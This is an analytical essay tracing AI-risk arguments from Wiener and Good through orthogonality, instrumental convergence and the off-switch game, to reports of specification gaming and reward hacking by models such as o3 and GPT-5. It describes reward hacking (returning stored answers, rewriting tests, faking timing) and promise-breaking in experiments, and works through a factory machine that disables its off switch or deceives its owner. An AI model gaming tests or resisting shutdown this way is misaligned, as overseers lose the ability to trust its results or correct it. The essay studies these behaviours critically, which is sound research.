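Wiener explained how a machine could end up with the wrong purpose, but his machines had no reason to resist their owners. Good described machines far cleverer than people but wrote little about how their aims might go wrong. Most later writers started from the work of one or the other. To join the two arguments, they needed two general claims that neither man had argued for. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence does not by itself correct a bad goal. The second, instrumental convergence, is that surviving and gaining resources are useful for most goals.

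### Who read Good and who read Wiener

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought Good's 1965 paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine to a new audience at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He credited Good with seeing the runaway process but complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Such a machine, he wrote, would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. The complaint is fair to the 1965 paper but less fair to Good, who had mentioned extermination in 1958 and imagined a machine choosing its own operators in 1970, though Vinge's list of sources includes neither text.

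Vinge also argued against the idea that people could lock up such a machine and safely use its answers. He asks readers to imagine being held prisoner by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. An hour for the masters would be about 114 years for a prisoner, who would have plenty of time to think up "helpful advice" that would also set him free. This weakens Good's hope that the machine would tell people how to control it. But a human prisoner already wants to get out, and Vinge doesn't explain why a machine would. Vinge, who doesn't include Wiener among his thirty sources, comes closest to Wiener's problem in a daydream about a willing slave who satisfies "your every safe wish (whatever that means)".

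Later writers continued to cite Good's paper. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) lists it under the question of what happens if AI research succeeds. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) cite four of Good's works among earlier discussions of the subject. Yudkowsky quoted Good's famous paragraph in 2013, in a paper on how fast an intelligence explosion might go, and Bostrom quoted it in *Superintelligence* the following year.

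The computer scientist Stuart Russell is Wiener's clearest heir. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, opens with Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine and calls it one of the earliest explanations of what goes wrong when a powerful autonomous system has an incorrect objective. Russell later gave the sentence a blunter ending, "otherwise we're toast", in a talk that Long Now posted online.

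At least one modern writer probably also took Wiener's sentence from another modern source. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote him as saying that people cannot "interfere effectively" with the machine, where he wrote "efficiently interfere", and, like Gabriel and Ghazavi, they leave out his clause about speed. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) contains the same two changes. Two writers would be unlikely to make both changes independently.

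Freethink says that Wiener's concerns have "no doubt influenced" today's warnings. Russell's citations support this for one line of research, but not for everyone who gives such warnings. In 2013 a member of LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running discussion of AI risk, compared passages from Wiener's article with the forum's own essays and was struck by the overlap. In one of those essays, by Yudkowsky, a man asks a wish-granting device to get his mother out of a burning building, and the building explodes and hurls her out. This is very like "The Monkey's Paw", but stories about badly worded wishes are old enough that two writers could have thought of using them independently. The forum member's surprise suggests that Wiener was not commonly read there, though it doesn't show whether Yudkowsky had read him.

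Turing's readers have tended to add a step to his argument. Haggstrom (2020) writes that academics almost entirely ignored his 1951 warning for half a century, and that it is "but a small step" from machines taking control to the conclusion that everything depends on what motivates them. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, believes that Turing had in mind machines pursuing fixed objectives that people had given them. The step may be small, but Turing did not take it in either of his radio talks, and the idea of a badly specified objective comes from Wiener.

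### Why a cleverer machine would not correct its purpose

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named both general claims and argued for them together. He cites neither Good nor Wiener, but he does cite Chalmers's paper on the singularity, which starts from Good's argument.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Such skill can serve any end, so he sees no reason why greater intelligence should lead to one goal rather than another. An extremely intelligent machine could have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

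His reasoning is easier to follow if one separates a machine's forecasts from the rule it uses to rank plans. Suppose, with invented figures, that one plan for Wiener's bottle factory would make 1.8 million bottles and lose £100,000, and another would make 1.1 million and earn £50,000. From the same forecasts, a program that ranks plans by output picks the first, and one that ranks them by profit picks the second. Better forecasts would help each program find plans that score higher by its own rule. The first program might even predict correctly that its owner will be ruined and furious, but it would still pick the same plan because it ranks plans only by output.

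Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that a very intelligent machine would discover moral truths and act on them because it understood them. If David Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, understanding morality would not be enough. Even if Hume was wrong, the machine might have some other desire strong enough to override what it had learned. Or it might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral truths. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

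*Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) points out that Bostrom's replies to critics assume a machine whose final goals are overwhelming and stable. They would apply less well to a machine with many weak and shifting goals. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple machine might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

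The bigger limitation is that the orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. Bostrom writes in a footnote that it does not make any particular goal easy to install. A sand-counting superintelligence could be possible without being likely. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* moves a little closer to practice by defending a narrower thesis in three steps. It argues first that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, second that if people can build machines of human-level intelligence, they can build them with a very broad range of goals, and third that the same is then true of any superintelligence people could build, directly or through other machines. This still leaves open which goals people would probably give them. Bostrom thinks that calculating the digits of pi would be easier to install as a goal than human welfare, which is plausible if programmers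 have to write the goal down.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different objection in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They argue that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass humanity and escape its control refers to general intelligence of the human sort, which includes the ability to reflect on whether one's goals are worth having. A machine with that ability might reject a foolish goal. The claim that intelligence can serve any goal refers only to skill at finding ways to achieve it, and a machine with only that skill might never escape human control.

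Bostrom had partly answered Müller and Cannon in advance. He grants that full rationality may require more than skill at finding ways to achieve goals, but says that a system with only that skill could still be very powerful. This seems right. A machine that could predict people well enough to deceive them, and plan well enough to take their money, would be dangerous whether or not it reflected on its goals. But Müller and Cannon can reply that nobody has shown that such broad skill is possible without reflection.

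Reflection might not help anyway. A machine needs a standard to evaluate whether to keep making bottles, and if its only standard is the number of bottles, the evaluation will favor making more. People do revise their goals without any single fixed standard, and a machine might come to do the same. The objection therefore weakens the thesis as a prediction, but barely weakens the claim that such a machine could exist.

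### Why most purposes would favour survival

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) began his case with a seemingly harmless chess-playing robot. Unless its designers are very careful, he argued, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. In the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it, and he derives the rest of his argument from that definition.

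A robot whose only goal is to play chess acts to prevent people from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess. It would also protect the goal itself, because it judges any change by that goal, and if it became a draughts player it would win fewer games of chess. More space, time, matter and energy would help it play, as they help with almost anything. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, adds that nothing in a simple chess goal counts against killing a person who keeps trying to unplug the robot.

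Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", and the abstract of his *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge. He points out that people have good reason to file their tax returns whatever their other goals, but don't have a drive to do it.

Omohundro and Bostrom also disagree about how consistent such a machine's preferences would be. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore wastes fuel driving in circles. Competition removes only the inconsistencies that rivals are already exploiting, but Omohundro thinks a machine that can rewrite itself would look for all of them and remove them, until it behaved as if it were maximising a single quantity. Bostrom doubts this, because an agent that doesn't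 expect to meet anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort. Bostrom's argument is easier to defend because it doesn't require a perfectly consistent machine.

He claims only that some intermediate aims would help across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. An agent's goal must extend some way into the future to give it a reason to preserve itself. Even then, a program that can copy itself may have no reason to protect any particular copy, as long as some later system has the same goal. Even a modest goal may be unsafe. A machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to recheck its count, becoming slightly more certain each time, if it had nothing more valuable to do.

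Critics have doubted that real machines fit this description. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) objects that the AI systems of its day were algorithms, not goal-seeking systems. This is a good objection for an ordinary chess program, which considers only moves on the board, none of which protect its power supply. It is weaker for a system that makes plans about the wider world, because those plans can take its own off switch into account.

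*AI prediction case study 5* proposes human beings as a test. If machines could have any motive that a person can have, and most motives lead to these drives, people should show them too. Yet people are certainly not maximisers of expected utility. This counts against any claim that the drives are inevitable and overwhelming, but less against a moderate version, because people with very different ambitions do tend to look after their health and want more money. Bostrom notes that people usually gather far more than they need to live, though he attributes much of this to status.

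### Counting the goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the claim mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They assume a world with a finite number of states and a machine that observes that world completely, understands it perfectly, and always takes the best action for its reward. They use "power" to mean roughly the ability to achieve a range of goals.

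In an invented example, a machine can either switch off for good or stay on and settle permanently into one of three other states. Its reward depends only on its final state, and each of the four states has a different reward. The four rewards can be assigned in 24 ways. "Off" receives the highest in only 6 of them, so in the other 18 the best policy is to stay on. If the machine could reach 99 final states by staying on, switching off would be best in only one in a hundred assignments.

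Fewer assignments of the rewards favour being off because it is a single outcome, while staying on keeps many outcomes available. Survival has no special value in this count. Turner and colleagues' result is much more general than this example, but it relies on the same kind of symmetry, in which swapping rewards between states turns a goal that favours few options into one that favours many. "Most goals" therefore means most ways of assigning the rewards. Developers do not choose goals at random, and they can deliberately choose one of the six assignments that favour being off.

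In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a machine's goals are chosen at random, and asks what decision theory then predicts. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that leave more options open later. He does not find a bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and he concludes that the results support a prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. A real bias can still be small. If a machine has 100 possible plans, and seizing power is twice as likely as any other to suit its goal, the probability that it seizes power is 2 in 101, or about 2 per cent.

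Thorstad, who also criticised the argument for an intelligence explosion, examines results of this kind in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024). He thinks they fall well short of showing that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. The results concern keeping a few options open in a small mathematical world. Even if power is useful for many goals, it does not follow that a machine would seek so much of it that people permanently lose theirs.

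In reply to these critics, one can point to Turner and Tadepalli, who showed in 2022 that similar results hold for many ways of making decisions that fall short of perfect optimisation. The assumption of perfect optimisation therefore matters less than it first seems. Developers may not choose goals at random, but they do want machines that finish long projects, and an interruption sets back such a machine more than one with nothing left to do. Gallow's and Thorstad's main point still holds. The theorems give a reason to look for power-seeking in a particular machine, but they do not show how likely it is. Estimating that likelihood requires knowing the machine's goal, its options and what it would lose by taking each one.

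### The factory and its switch

An invented version of Wiener's bottle factory can plan, and it judges its plans only by how many bottles they would produce. It predicts that it will make 1,000,000 if it keeps running and none if its owner switches it off, and it estimates a 20 per cent chance that he will. It could disable the switch, but doing so would reduce its output by 10,000 bottles.

If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.8 × 1,000,000 = 800,000 bottles. If it disables the switch, it can expect 1,000,000 − 10,000 = 990,000. It therefore disables the switch, though nobody gave it a wish to survive. More generally, if *B* is the output at stake, *p* the chance of a stop and *c* the cost of preventing one, disabling the switch pays whenever

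*pB* > *c*.

With these figures, *pB* is 200,000 and *c* is 10,000, so the decision is clear. But it depends on several assumptions, and changing any one of them can remove or reverse the advantage.

| Assumption changed | Expected bottles if it leaves the switch alone | Expected bottles if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800,000 | 990,000 |
| The chance of a stop is only 1 per cent | 990,000 | 990,000 |
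| After a stop, another machine makes 950,000 bottles | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| The owner can stop it only after the last bottle | 1,000,000 | 990,000 |
| One attempt in four fails and ends all production | 800,000 | 742,500 |
| The program deducts 300,000 points for disabling the switch | 800,000 | 690,000 |

In the third row, the machine counts bottles no matter who makes them, so it has no reason to disable the switch if its replacement is good enough. A machine that counted only its own bottles would still disable it. The deduction in the last row covers only the act that the programmer thought of, so the machine might instead distract the owner or send him a false stock report. Omohundro warns that an intelligent system would treat any barrier as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second machine that the restriction does not cover. Like Wiener's owner, the programmer must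 then try to list in advance everything that matters.

### A machine that is unsure what its owner wants

Wiener wanted people to be sure of the purpose beforehand. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, proposes giving the machine a different kind of purpose. It describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot has to learn this from what she does.

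In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that began with no idea of her tastes would then conclude that she prefers paperclips, guess that a paperclip is worth about 0.75 to her, and make 90 of them, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she shows that she has little preference between them, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own work to gain 3.2 on the robot's. Wiener had expected trouble whenever communication about a purpose was incomplete, and in this game both sides have a reason to improve that communication.

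In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues apply the same idea to the off switch. They quote Turing's remark about turning off the power at strategic moments and ask when a machine would allow it. Their robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the setting as a game in which chance first sets the value of the action, which only the person learns.

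Suppose the factory's goal is now to benefit its owner rather than to make bottles. It assigns an 80 per cent chance that another production run would gain him £100,000, and a 20 per cent chance that the market has collapsed and the run would lose him £300,000. These figures are again invented.

- If it goes ahead without asking, the expected gain is 0.8 × £100,000 − 0.2 × £300,000 = £20,000.
- If it switches itself off, the gain is zero.
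- If it waits, and he knows the market and decides sensibly, he allows the good run and stops the bad one, so the expected gain is 0.8 × £100,000 = £80,000.

Waiting is worth £60,000 more than going ahead, and disabling the switch would lose that advantage. The chance of a stop is 20 per cent, the same as when the factory counted bottles. In that version a stop was simply a loss and gave no useful information. Here the owner stops the factory only when running it would hurt him, so his decision shows whether it would.

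The result holds only if the owner's judgement is reliable enough, given how unsure the machine is. If he makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, in good markets and bad alike, the expected gain from waiting is £80,000 − £140,000*e*. Waiting is then better than going ahead as long as he is wrong less than about 43 per cent of the time. If the factory is instead 99 per cent sure that the run is good, going ahead is worth £96,000, and waiting is better only if he is wrong less than about 3 per cent of the time. If the machine is completely certain, going ahead is better than waiting for an owner who ever makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that people would sometimes want a machine not to defer, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

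A machine that was completely unsure what its owner wanted would keep the switch working but do nothing useful, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to represent the machine's uncertainty accurately. They also admit that in their game, the owner's decision is the machine's only source of information about what he wants. If the factory could learn about the market by itself, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide.

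The game also assumes away Wiener's other premise, that people may not know enough to intervene in time. The robot announces its plan and waits, and the person knows whether the plan is good for her. Wiener's owner didn't know about the unsold bottles until he was ruined. A machine that allows itself to be switched off doesn't help someone who can't tell when to do it. Somebody also still has to put a purpose into the machine, by giving it the aim of serving its owner and a sound way of learning from what the owner does.

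### From a ruined owner to an existential risk

In Wiener's story, the wrong purpose bankrupts one manufacturer, who can then turn the factory off. If the factory became a superb planner and the orthogonality thesis is true, it might still pursue bottle output, only more successfully. If instrumental convergence also applies, it would have a reason to stop its owner from turning it off and to acquire more glass, electricity and money than he meant it to have, though it might not be able to do either.

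In the fifth row of the table, one attempt in four to disable the switch fails, and the factory does better not to try. An attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 81 per cent (800,000 divided by 990,000). Below that level the factory does best by leaving the switch alone, so the owner can learn nothing about its purpose from its good behaviour. Once the factory is capable enough, its best plan changes, although its goal is the same. Bostrom makes the same point about a machine that calculates the digits of pi. It would cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced more digits, but if destroying people would produce more, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

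Defeating one owner is much easier than permanently defeating everyone. Bostrom's argument for unlimited resource gathering is strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals and the technology to expand easily. He accepts that agents without such technology may often find further resources not worth the effort, and that powerful competitors complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands. Great capability therefore makes a machine's resistance likely to succeed and also makes it worthwhile for the machine to take resources on a scale that threatens humanity.

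The argument also fails if any of its other parts is missing. A very capable machine with the right purpose might guard its switch against vandals, but its owner would want it to. If intelligence corrected bad goals, the factory would stop making bottles that went unsold. If the factory had no reason to resist shutdown, it would do damage only until somebody turned it off, though in a war that could be too late.

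Russell writes that all it takes "to assure catastrophe" is a highly competent machine and people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly. This concisely combines Wiener's argument with Good's, but "assure" is too strong. Russell expects machines that pursue a fixed objective to take steps in advance against anyone who might interfere, which is an example of instrumental convergence. To cause a catastrophe, these machines would also need people to give them access and permissions, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats as a separate condition.

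## Goals That Differ from the Ones Trained For

In Wiener's bottle factory, somebody writes the purpose into the program. Developers of today's AI systems mostly write a rule that scores a system's behaviour instead, and a training procedure adjusts the system until it scores well. This allows both specification gaming, where the rule rewards the wrong thing, and goal misgeneralization, where the rule is right but the system learns the wrong goal.

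### How a reward changes a network

A neural network turns what it observes into an action using a large set of numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, the scoring rule returns a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make rewarded actions more likely. Good proposed a related method in 1965, which was to strengthen "successfully used" connections.

Suppose a small network controls only whether a character in a video game steps left or right. It steps right with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*)), and *θ* starts at 0, so *p* starts at 50 per cent. When a step to the right earns a reward *r*, a standard rule adds *αr*(1 − *p*) to *θ*, where *α* sets the speed of learning. With *r* at 10 and *α* at 0.1, *θ* rises to 0.5 and *p* to about 62 per cent. The calculation uses the size of the reward and the action that came before it, but not the reason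 for the reward, so the change in *θ* does not record that the 10 points were for picking up a coin.

Now let *θ* = *ac* + *b*, where *c* is 1 when the coin is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, *a* is the network's tendency to move toward the coin, and *b* is a fixed tendency to go right. If the coin is always on the right in training, only the sum of *a* and *b* affects what the network does. A coin-following network with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 and a right-going network with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3 both step right 98 per cent of the time. With the coin on the left, the coin-follower steps right 12 per cent of the time and the right-goer 88 per cent. Nobody chose which of the two networks to produce, though Samuel would have insisted that nothing comes out of either that people did not put in.

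Neither network represents the concept of reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about large models, which can reliably earn high reward without representing that concept.

### The boat and the coin

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of specification gaming in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players want to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The program's developers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race, but the program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

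DeepMind (2020) explains that extra rewards along the way can change which strategy is best unless they have a special mathematical form. One such form rewards progress and subtracts the same amount for going backwards, so a full circle earns no net reward. The boat closely resembles the bottle factory because both maximise a number that their owners chose badly.

Human judgments can also be a faulty scoring rule, as they were for the mechanical claw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate.

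In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to show experimentally that an agent can learn a goal different from the one it was trained for. Their main example was CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Only the coin earned points (10), which was exactly what they wanted to reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and travelled skilfully to the end of the level.

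An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a later version of the experiment, the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined such an agent's internals and found signs that it did not represent the coin at all.

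Langosco and colleagues distinguish this fault from incompetence by comparing the probability of the agent's actions if it were pursuing some goal with their probability if it were following a fixed routine. If the actions are more probable on average under the goal explanation and the reward is low, they call the result goal misgeneralization. They calculated these probabilities for a simple grid world. For CoinRun, they proposed a goal that fitted the agent's behaviour and tested it against a rival explanation, that the agent was heading for the wall.

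Some researchers expect an agent to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to detect than the real one or gives more frequent feedback. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

In another of their games, the agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys earned nothing. This is a small, real case of what Bostrom imagined in 2002, a subgoal becoming a goal in its own right. Samuel's checkers program kept learning, so it could have dropped such a habit, but this agent had stopped learning before it reached levels with spare keys.

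Sometimes training doesn't settle what the right goal would be. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if the same behaviour is optimal for both throughout training. An agent trained there may pursue the wrong one elsewhere. Language models are vulnerable too. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer in the training set was always option A, and the model learned to choose by position.

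More varied training is an effective remedy in these games, but developers have to think of what to vary, such as the coin's position. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that when coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agent could find them anywhere in a level.

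Outside games, the two faults are harder to separate. A program trained to recognise pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture, since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. In a review for MIRI, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) counts this as reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues group it with the CoinRun agent, which seems better because the scoring rule was right and the program relied on the wrong clue.

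### Models that know what the user meant

The boat's program had no information about races, so it could not take into account that people wanted it to finish. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contrasts it with modern language models, which can describe what their designers want. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software compared the result with a correct answer it had already calculated. The program o3 wrote found and returned that stored answer. It also disabled part of the timing, so it seemed almost infinitely fast.

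METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and every answer was "no". On some other tasks, it reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted. o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs across one broad set of tasks, but in every run of one task from a set where models could see the whole scoring function.

METR tried adding instructions to another task, running each version 20 times. According to the table that Rogero reprints, o3 planned to cheat in 16 runs with the original wording, 16 when METR added "Please do not cheat," and 19 when METR asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. The differences are too small to mean much, but plain requests clearly did not solve the problem.

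In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the automatic tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification, so that a model could pass only by cheating. In one task, a correct function should return 2, but the altered test required 3. The researchers told models to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so any pass broke those instructions.

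On realistic multi-file tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of those with one altered value and 54 per cent of those whose tests contradicted one another. On simpler, single-file tasks with one altered value, it passed only 2.9 per cent. Some models rewrote the tests. Others wrote an object that compared as equal to anything, or a function that counted how often the test had called it and changed its output accordingly. *EvilGenie* (2025) also reports explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

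Neither METR nor Zhong and colleagues rewarded the models during these tests. METR therefore treats the cheating as a habit from training, where it had presumably sometimes been rewarded. If so, specification gaming in training produced a tendency that carried over to new tasks, and both faults contributed to the cheating.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models learn something broader than a set of tricks. They made two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both were then given a task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and had to choose between keeping that promise and completing the work.

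The experiment used versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned from documents that the grader wanted the task finished, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version had already been breaking its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so their main effect was to make it honest when it believed that the grader wanted honesty.

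They also examined two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. The invented documents described only which coding style the grader preferred and never mentioned editing tests. The cheating training raised one model's average shift towards the preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points, but raised the other's only from 2 to 15, so learning to cheat does not always produce an equally strong general tendency to follow the grader's preferences.

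### Literal-mindedness and knowing departure

Wiener expected machines to do what people said instead of what they meant, but the models in these experiments often did neither. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, a machine that followed its instructions literally would have written the function as specified, left the tests alone and failed them. A machine that took "Please do not cheat" literally would not have cheated. In both cases, literal obedience would have given people what they wanted.

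Wiener's picture combines two claims. The first is that the machine doesn't know what its owner wants. This was true of the boat, but not of o3 on the tasks where it could say that its plan went against the user's intention. The second is that a machine that does know what its owner wants may still not act on it. Wiener came close to saying this in 1964, when he wrote that a goal-seeking mechanism will not necessarily seek our goals, and the experiments support it. They are also evidence against the hope that a system able to understand its developers' goals would adopt them, though they cannot show whether a far more intelligent system would behave the same way.

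His advice to be sure of "the purpose put into the machine" is also ambiguous now, because people put purposes into a machine in at least two places, the training reward and the wording of a request, and these can conflict. Rewording a request does not change the reward used in training. If the advice applies to the reward, following it would have prevented the trouble with the boat but not with the CoinRun agent, whose developers had rewarded exactly what they wanted.

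The wording of the prompt still matters. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the simpler tasks with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time with the loosest prompt, which asked it to pass all the tests, and 1 per cent of the time with the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. With the same change, o3's cheating rate fell from above 85 per cent to 33 per cent. METR's added instructions may have had less effect because they told the model what to avoid without giving it an alternative, although the tasks also differed.

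### Bad tests, role-play or goals?

A sceptic can attribute much of the cheating to the design of the experiments. Zhong and colleagues gave models impossible tasks, with up to ten attempts at each and a report after every failure. When models were allowed to stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the realistic tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero. A model that cheats only when it has no honest way to finish may be cheating because of pressure rather than a settled aim of its own.

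METR suggests that the models might also see some tasks as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. When METR told o3 that its work would help Alzheimer's research, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs, but METR admits that the story was probably obviously contrived. o3 gave its ten answers of "no" after making the plan, so they show that it could recognise cheating when asked, but leave doubt about whether it had the user's wishes in mind while it planned. METR's staff partly addressed this doubt by reading, with OpenAI's help, samples of the reasoning that o3 wrote before its answers, where they found it reasoning explicitly about how to cheat.

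Højmark and colleagues have the best evidence that training produced something like a goal. One way to check that a torpedo is purposeful, in Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's sense, is to move its target. Højmark and colleagues did much the same when they changed what the model believed the grader wanted, and its behaviour changed to match. They changed the belief through training because a model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. The role-play explanation could still be right if the training documents taught the model a story, which it then acted out. But that explanation would have to account for why the late version's behaviour followed the belief so much more than the early version's did. It would also have to account for why, when the documents set the grader's taste in coding style against someone else's, the late version favoured the grader's taste more than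 the early one did, while the model's choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

This evidence comes from one training run, mostly with short programming tasks, and the extra documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The versions tested had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the public version of o3. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

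### From a high score to lasting power

In 2025 METR called the cheating it had seen "relatively benign", because it was easy to detect and the models described it openly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how their scorer worked. Agents that desire a good score can therefore harm outsiders, but permanently disempowering humanity would take much more.

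The experiments support the second and seventh elements of the modern argument, since they show scoring rules that reward the wrong thing and training that produces goals nobody specified. They give much less support to the fourth, that most goals favour self-preservation and resource gathering. A model whose only goal is a high score on the present task has a reason to keep running until the task is scored, and perhaps to tamper with the scorer, but no reason to protect itself or gather resources afterwards. A model that aims for high scores on all its future tasks, or seeks approval to protect some other goal, has more to gain from lasting power. Højmark and colleagues did not try to distinguish these cases, and none of the experiments measured whether a model could defeat people determined to stop it.

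It is also unclear whether the problem grows with ability. Rogero finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that studies have produced mixed results on whether they cheat more often. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Another benchmark Rogero cites showed less cheating among more capable models.

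Moving the coin worked in CoinRun because an agent that merely ran to the right then lost points, but this remedy may fail against a model that aims to satisfy its grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which correctly guesses what the grader will reward scores well in every training task, so adding more tasks doesn't penalise it. Punishing the cheating that a monitor catches has a similar weakness, because according to METR it also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. METR suggests repairing the scoring rule whenever a monitor finds an exploit. That removes the particular fault, but a model that behaves well only to get a good score may still look the same in tests as one that pursues what its developers intended.
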